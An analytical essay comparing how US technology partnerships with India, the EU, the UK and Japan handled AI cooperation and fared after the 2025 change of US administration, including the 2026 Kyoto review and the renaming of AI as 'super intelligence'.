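TRUST's main AI project is a US–India Roadmap on Accelerating AI Infrastructure, which is supposed to identify obstacles to large data centres with American technology. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser lists financing, power, connectivity and regulatory approvals as the obstacles. It describes "active preparations" in early 2025 and milestones "expected by end 2025", but does not say what the milestones are or whether the governments met that date.

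The roadmap deals with real problems, since data centres need a reliable electricity supply and investors will hesitate if approvals take years. But the British plan would give academic researchers a share of public machines, whereas the Indian one mainly concerns large commercial investments. Indian universities and start-ups would benefit only if somebody also arranged affordable access for them.

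### Exports

Both Technology Prosperity Deals promote exports of the "full stack", meaning everything a customer needs to run AI. The British text lists chips, data centres and models. The Japanese text is wider and includes software, applications and "related standards". The standards matter commercially because a country that adopts a supplier's technical standards will find it easier to keep buying from that supplier.

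The same American export policy offers India a different role from the one it offers the UK and Japan. These texts describe the two allies as fellow exporters, while TRUST describes India as a place to build. The roadmap is specifically about US-origin infrastructure, and the Indian government's description of it includes no promise to help sell Indian AI abroad. This may still suit India, which wanted access to American technology from the start.

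The Japanese deal also pairs exports with restrictions. The two governments intend to enforce their existing protection measures rigorously and to strengthen them for sensitive technologies. The AI section of the British deal has no such clause, although a later section covers research security. TRUST combines the two aims by promising to protect technology and reform export controls while easing barriers to trade.

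### The "super intelligence" statement of October 2026

The United States and Japan reviewed their deal in Kyoto on 4 October 2026 and issued a joint statement the next day. According to IANS, the statement refers to AI as "super intelligence". Researchers normally use that term for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field, so readers could think the statement had abruptly changed subject.

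The explanation is probably bureaucratic. In September Trump had ordered federal departments and agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The order covers federal communications and documents (Open Magazine, *Artificial No More, Donald Trump Renames AI 'Super Intelligence'*). The new term also appeared that week in a science initiative endorsed by the United States and 16 other countries, including Japan (IANS, *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push*, 2026). Partner governments seem willing to accept Washington's vocabulary in a shared text. It would be a mistake to read the Kyoto statement as an agreement on how to control machines more capable than people.

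The United States and Japan made familiar promises of more dialogue on AI, best practices for industry standards and a secure "innovation ecosystem". They also want to promote trusted AI and a "pro-innovation" regulatory environment across the Indo-Pacific, which extends the deal's export aims to other countries' rules. The United States reaffirmed $20 million it had announced at the 2025 summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, and Japan said it intended to match the sum. The money is presumably for the regional plans, because IANS mentions it straight after them.

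The newest element is "physical SI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Japan would contribute hardware, factory data and experience in making industrial robots, while the United States would contribute AI models. The governments plan exchanges, joint research, competitions and a map of the supply chain. Robots that act on a model's decisions raise safety questions, but the report of the statement contains nothing on testing such robots.

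### Why the AI content differs

One possible explanation is that security officials steer a dialogue towards defence and chips and neglect AI governance. iCET fits this explanation well, since its two security advisors made much more progress on drones and semiconductors than on trustworthy AI.

The TTC is a problem for this theory because ministers ran it, yet its closest cooperation was also on security matters such as export controls. TRUST is a problem too, because it is led by the same two offices that led iCET, yet AI infrastructure is now central to it. Security advisors may be comfortable with AI when it means buildings and chips, which would preserve part of the theory. But leadership alone can't explain why AI mattered so much more in 2025 than in 2023.

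Whether each side had an office working on AI risks seems to have mattered more. The British and American institutes could test models together because both had the staff. European and American experts could agree on terms because they were already writing rules and standards at home. iCET had two busy security councils and, until its last two weeks, no Indian institute. An institute makes joint testing possible, but the governments also have to want it. Japan had an institute from early 2024, yet its main joint product with the Americans was a comparison of documents.

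The other explanation is that the change of US administration shifted the focus of all the partnerships from risk to exports. The dates support this. The TTC's 2022 roadmap had risk management in its title, while the AI sections of the later British and Japanese deals do not contain the word "risk" and use "safety" only in the name of Japan's institute. The promise to "refocus" the work with that institute is the clearest evidence, because it shows that the two governments meant to change existing work.

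However, "all" is too strong, because the institutes still study the most advanced models under the British deal, and the Japanese deal still uses the word "trustworthy" to describe AI. The change also didn't come only from Washington. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, about four months before the US dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. The second Trump administration has no comparable deal with the EU that could show a shift.

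India fits this pattern least well. The Biden administration had already promised easier exports of high-performance computers in the first iCET fact sheet, and iCET had done little work on AI risk that TRUST could abandon.

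## What survived the change of US administration

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, a partnership could keep or lose its name regardless of whether its work continued. Four questions therefore help measure durability: whether the name lasted, whether officials kept meeting regularly, whether anybody still paid for projects, and whether the governments delivered on their earlier promises.

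| Partner | Name | Regular meetings | Funded projects | Earlier promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | TRUST replaced iCET in February 2025 | Working-level talks, but no clear review by the national security advisors | Company investments and a new fellowship | Mixed |
| EU | The TTC had no formal end | Dormant by May 2025 | Chip purchases under a separate trade deal | Exchanges on chip supply, due to run until 2027 |
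| UK | A new deal in September 2025 | No yearly talks while the deal is on hold | Private pledges, some of them since abandoned | The AI institutes' 2024 agreement should be unaffected |
| Japan | A new deal in October 2025 | A review in Kyoto in October 2026 | A $1 billion research partnership | Older research and space projects continued |

### India: a new name and fewer formal reviews

Chaudhuri and Bhandari published their assessment of iCET two weeks before the 2024 US election. They set out plans for the following year, including a possible biotechnology summit in the first half of 2025, so they evidently thought the work could continue under a new president. But they also reported some talk of "iCET fatigue", and one of their options for reform was to replace iCET with something new. Days before the inauguration, StratNews Global's *Can India US Critical Technology Partnership Survive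 Trump?* noted, as a reason for optimism, that India and the United States had completed three of their four "foundational" agreements on military cooperation during Trump's first term.

Trump and Modi replaced iCET with TRUST less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration. Carnegie India's *TRUST and Tariffs* (2025) calls TRUST "essentially a rebranded iCET" and treats the new name as a sign that both US parties supported the partnership. The two leaders also promised a network for innovators, INDUS Innovation, modelled on the INDUS-X network for defence start-ups.

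The same joint statement committed India and the United States to negotiate the first part of a trade agreement by autumn 2025, which proved much harder. The US trade deficit with India was $45.7 billion in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On 2 April 2025 Trump announced tariffs of 26 per cent on Indian goods, then paused most of them for negotiations. He also repeatedly claimed to have mediated a ceasefire between India and Pakistan that May, which Indian officials denied. Carnegie India suggested that working-level officials could advance TRUST in the meantime.

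Relations then got worse. Washington imposed punitive tariffs later in 2025, and The Hitavada's *US-India ties vital for global security* (2026) describes a "major downturn". Modi and Trump met in France in June 2026 and told their officials to reach a trade agreement as soon as possible. By October, India's finance minister was saying the talks had plateaued, according to Aamer's *The Energy Imperative Behind Rubio's Mumbai Visit* (2026). India also faced possible sanctions under a new US law aimed at Russia and Iran, until Trump granted a 60-day waiver. Lalwani's *As Rubio Lands in India* (2026) nevertheless argues that the partnership's foundations remain sturdy.

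The tariffs and the staff losses at the US National Security Council together seem to have slowed senior-level work on TRUST, though their separate effects are difficult to distinguish. An October Hindustan Times headline about a council trip to "revive" technology ties implies that those ties had weakened.

Working-level contacts continued, much as Carnegie India had recommended. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg held technology talks with India's electronics ministry in June 2026. Days later, senior officials from both countries said the partnership was moving from policy frameworks to concrete projects, according to IANS's *India-Us deepen AI, chip partnership* (2026).

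India has also joined Pax Silica, the State Department's supply chain group. Helberg said in June that India had the potential to be a "comprehensive partner", according to IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026). He mentioned TRUST as existing cooperation and said Pax Silica would allow the two countries to do more on chip manufacturing and mineral processing, two of TRUST's main subjects. Pax Silica could strengthen TRUST's work in these areas, or it could gradually take that work over and leave TRUST existing mostly in name.

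Officials still use the TRUST label for now. Amar Ujala's *क्या है ट्रस्ट?* ("What is TRUST?", 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, posted a list of areas for cooperation under TRUST that included undersea cables. The same month, Gor launched a TRUST Fellowship in Bengaluru. It pays American postdoctoral researchers and early-career faculty to spend 12 months on joint projects with Indian institutions, in fields such as AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and biotechnology. IANS's *US Ambassador Sergio Gor launches TRUST Fellowship* (2026) names two backers, the investment firm of Kris Gopalakrishnan and the philanthropy of Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, and three partner institutions, all five of them Indian. The fellowship is a real project, but it is weak evidence that the US government is willing to spend its own money on TRUST.

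The record on earlier promises is mixed, partly because companies had made many of them. The American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials had promised a $400 million engineering centre and opened the first part in March 2024. Lam Research, another equipment maker, had offered to train 60,000 Indian engineers. Chaudhuri and Bhandari expected about 2,800 students to take part in 2024. At that rate the training would take more than twenty years, though they expected enrolment to grow. Both plans depended more on the companies than on who was president.

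The government projects are harder to assess. In June 2025 Carnegie India still listed the American authorisation for jet engine technology among iCET's achievements, but did not mention a signed production contract. The outcome of the AI infrastructure roadmap is also unclear.

### The EU: a council without meetings

The TTC fared worse. In May 2025 Institut Montaigne described it as "effectively defunct", although its formal end had "yet to be declared". Wider EU–US relations were also strained. In March 2025 the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and von der Leyen's head of cabinet, Björn Seibert, travelled to Washington, reportedly with a proposal to end all tariffs on industrial goods, but could not get a meeting with Mike Waltz, then the national security advisor.

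Some technical work may have outlasted the ministerial meetings. In April 2024 the US and EU extended for three years their early warning system for semiconductor supply disruptions and their exchange of information about semiconductor subsidies, so both are due to run until spring 2027. Institut Montaigne thought specialists should be able to continue these exchanges but called their future increasingly uncertain. It urged the EU to keep the most useful parts of the TTC even without the council.

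The TTC had already shown its limits under Biden. In January 2025, his outgoing administration issued export rules for advanced chips and AI models without coordinating them through the TTC. The rules favoured ten western EU members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, and placed the rest of the bloc under tighter limits, alongside India. The Biden administration had set up both the TTC and iCET, yet neither dialogue had secured the best access for India or the whole EU.

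Technology returned to the transatlantic agenda through the EU's trade deal with Trump, which commits the EU to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, according to *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* (Stan, 2026). The purchases give American companies sales and may give Europe the computing power it needs, but they don't replace the TTC's working groups, where regulators met to compare export controls and draft standards. It is unclear whether officials revived any of those groups in 2026.

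### The UK: a deal that depended on another deal

The British case is unusual because Trump himself had agreed to the deal that stalled. He and Prime Minister Keir Starmer agreed to it during Trump's state visit in September 2025, but it did not take effect on signing. Under the White House memorandum, it becomes operative "alongside substantive progress" on formalising and implementing the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade agreement the two governments reached that May.

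The memorandum does not define substantive progress or provide a procedure for deciding whether it has happened. Either government could therefore hold back cooperation on quantum computers or cancer research because it was unhappy about food standards. Neither was legally obliged to cooperate, so the clause added little to their power to stop, but it established in advance that a trade dispute would be an acceptable reason for doing so.

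The United States used that reason within three months. In December 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who had also signed the Japanese deal, wrote on X that the UK had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before the technology deal could resume. Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* reports that American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods. British business secretary Peter Kyle had been in Washington for trade talks a week earlier, and the two sides had agreed to continue negotiating in 2026.

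Talks on the technology deal restarted in February 2026, but *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) still described its revival as partial in late October. Two disputes over digital policy remained, one over the Online Safety Act, which regulates internet platforms, and the other over the UK's 2 per cent tax on the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. The first Trump administration threatened tariffs over that tax in 2020, before any of the technology partnerships began.

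Kyle still thought the deal was a useful model. In June he suggested that the UK and the EU explore a similar technology partnership (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*). But while companies announced £31 billion of investment with the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure, they have since abandoned some of it.

The UK also changed government in 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. He had earlier suggested that he would support stronger regulation of technology. PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) reports that British diplomats told Trump officials Burnham would not target American technology firms. In August, his government said it was willing to discuss the digital tax. *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham* (Lawless, 2026) reports that Trump was friendly when the two men met in New York in September and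 said relations were better than under the previous prime minister.

That week Burnham also announced a separate partnership with the United States on AI for defence (Koopman 2026, *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal*, reported on the morning of the meeting). On the same visit he called for global AI rules through the G20, an idea that Trump rejects (Stan 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). So military cooperation could move ahead while the two governments still disagreed about taxes, online safety and how to govern AI.

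The suspension should not have ended the older agreement that the countries' AI institutes signed in 2024 either, because the White House memorandum leaves existing agreements unchanged. In principle, the institutes could continue testing models together regardless of the trade talks.

### Japan: the most work still under way

Japan does best on most of the measures, though a new deal replaced the CoRe name. In October 2026, almost a year after signing that deal, Kratsios travelled to Kyoto to review it with Japan's science minister, Furukawa Toshiharu. One review does not establish a routine, but the two governments held it although no schedule required it and Japan had changed ministers.

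Japan was the first foreign partner in the Genesis Mission. Its $1 billion research partnership with the United States, dated June 2026, is the clearest example of new public money under Trump in any of the four partnerships.

Other results in the Kyoto statement depended less on the deal. NASA launched the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope in August 2026, with optical parts from Japan and Japanese ground stations receiving its data. A space telescope takes many years to build, so Japan's contribution reflects the two space agencies' long relationship more than a memorandum signed ten months before. Medicine supplies are a better example of new work. The two sides have chosen a first group of essential active ingredients to study, and their regulators have set up a platform for sharing information about advanced manufacturing, according to IANS.

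Two days before the Kyoto meeting, the governments also extended their 1988 science and technology agreement indefinitely and added protections for intellectual property. The agreement has lasted through every US administration since Ronald Reagan's. It is unclear what became of the $4.5 billion the two countries promised in 2021 for secure networks, but they are still doing joint research on 6G.

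Japan had also eased trade tensions with the United States by agreeing to a $550 billion investment pact. The first two rounds put $36 billion and $73 billion into American projects, mainly in energy and minerals. According to Stan, trade minister Akazawa Ryosei said in September that AI and semiconductors would carry "very significant weight" in the third round.

### Why some lasted better than others

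None of these analysts compares how all four partnerships fared under Trump. Such a comparison counts against the simplest versions of several explanations, though it can't show which explanation is right.

The evidence is mixed on whether national security advisors protect a partnership by working closely with the head of government. India offers some support, since TRUST kept security advisors in charge and retained most of iCET's agenda. But security advisors did not run the Japanese deal, which has done better. Kratsios spoke for the United States on both the British and Japanese deals. He suspended the British deal and travelled to Kyoto to review the Japanese one, so the choice of American office can't explain the difference between them.

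Perhaps loose arrangements last longer because a new president can easily reshape them. ThePrint's *Carnegie India report on iCET highlights successes* (2024) noted that Carnegie India had advised against giving iCET too much formal structure. The contrast between iCET, which Trump could quickly rename, and the TTC, with its ten working groups, seems to support this advice. But the British deal counts against the theory, because it was at least as loose as iCET and a post on X was enough to announce its suspension. Japan's 1988 agreement also counts against it, because it is the most established arrangement in the group and both governments chose to keep it.

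An initiative's association with Biden better explains whether Trump's officials kept its name than whether they continued its work. They did not keep iCET, CoRe or the Atlantic Declaration as the main label for cooperation, but they kept most of iCET's content. They also suspended a British deal that Biden had nothing to do with. Institut Montaigne reports that European officials designed the TTC to work whoever won the 2020 election, so it was less of a Biden project than it looked.

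The explanation based on a partner's usefulness against China fits Japan and, to some extent, India. Chaudhuri and Bhandari asked whether iCET would survive better relations between Washington and Beijing, or between New Delhi and Beijing. The EU is the main problem for this explanation, since the TTC helped with export controls and much of its agenda concerned China. Washington may be able to bypass Brussels and get what it most needs from individual countries, such as the Netherlands with its chipmaking equipment, but allowing for this makes the explanation hard to disprove. American officials have also become less direct about China. When a reporter asked Helberg about working with India on risks from China, he answered that over-concentrated supply chains were "not unique to China" (IANS).

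Disputes over trade and digital regulation are the explanation with the most direct evidence, because Kratsios publicly made progress on trade the condition for resuming the British deal. The EU had similar disputes, while Japan's investment pact helped settle Japan's. India is the main exception. It faced punitive tariffs and still had no trade agreement in October 2026, yet the United States did not suspend TRUST, and the US ambassador launched a fellowship under that name. The British defence partnership is another exception. Trade disputes seem to do the most damage when a government deliberately ties technology cooperation to them, as in the text of the British deal.

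Four cases are too few to decide among five explanations, especially when the likely causes overlap. Japan, for example, was useful against China, avoided a long trade fight and had decades of scientific cooperation behind it, and any one of these might have been enough. The ranking also depends on the measure, since the TTC does better than iCET if survival is judged by name alone. All four went through the same change of president, so they are much better evidence of how this administration treats its partners than of how such arrangements survive elections in general. Chaudhuri and Bhandari thought a full assessment of iCET would need five or even ten years of evidence, and TRUST is not yet two years old.
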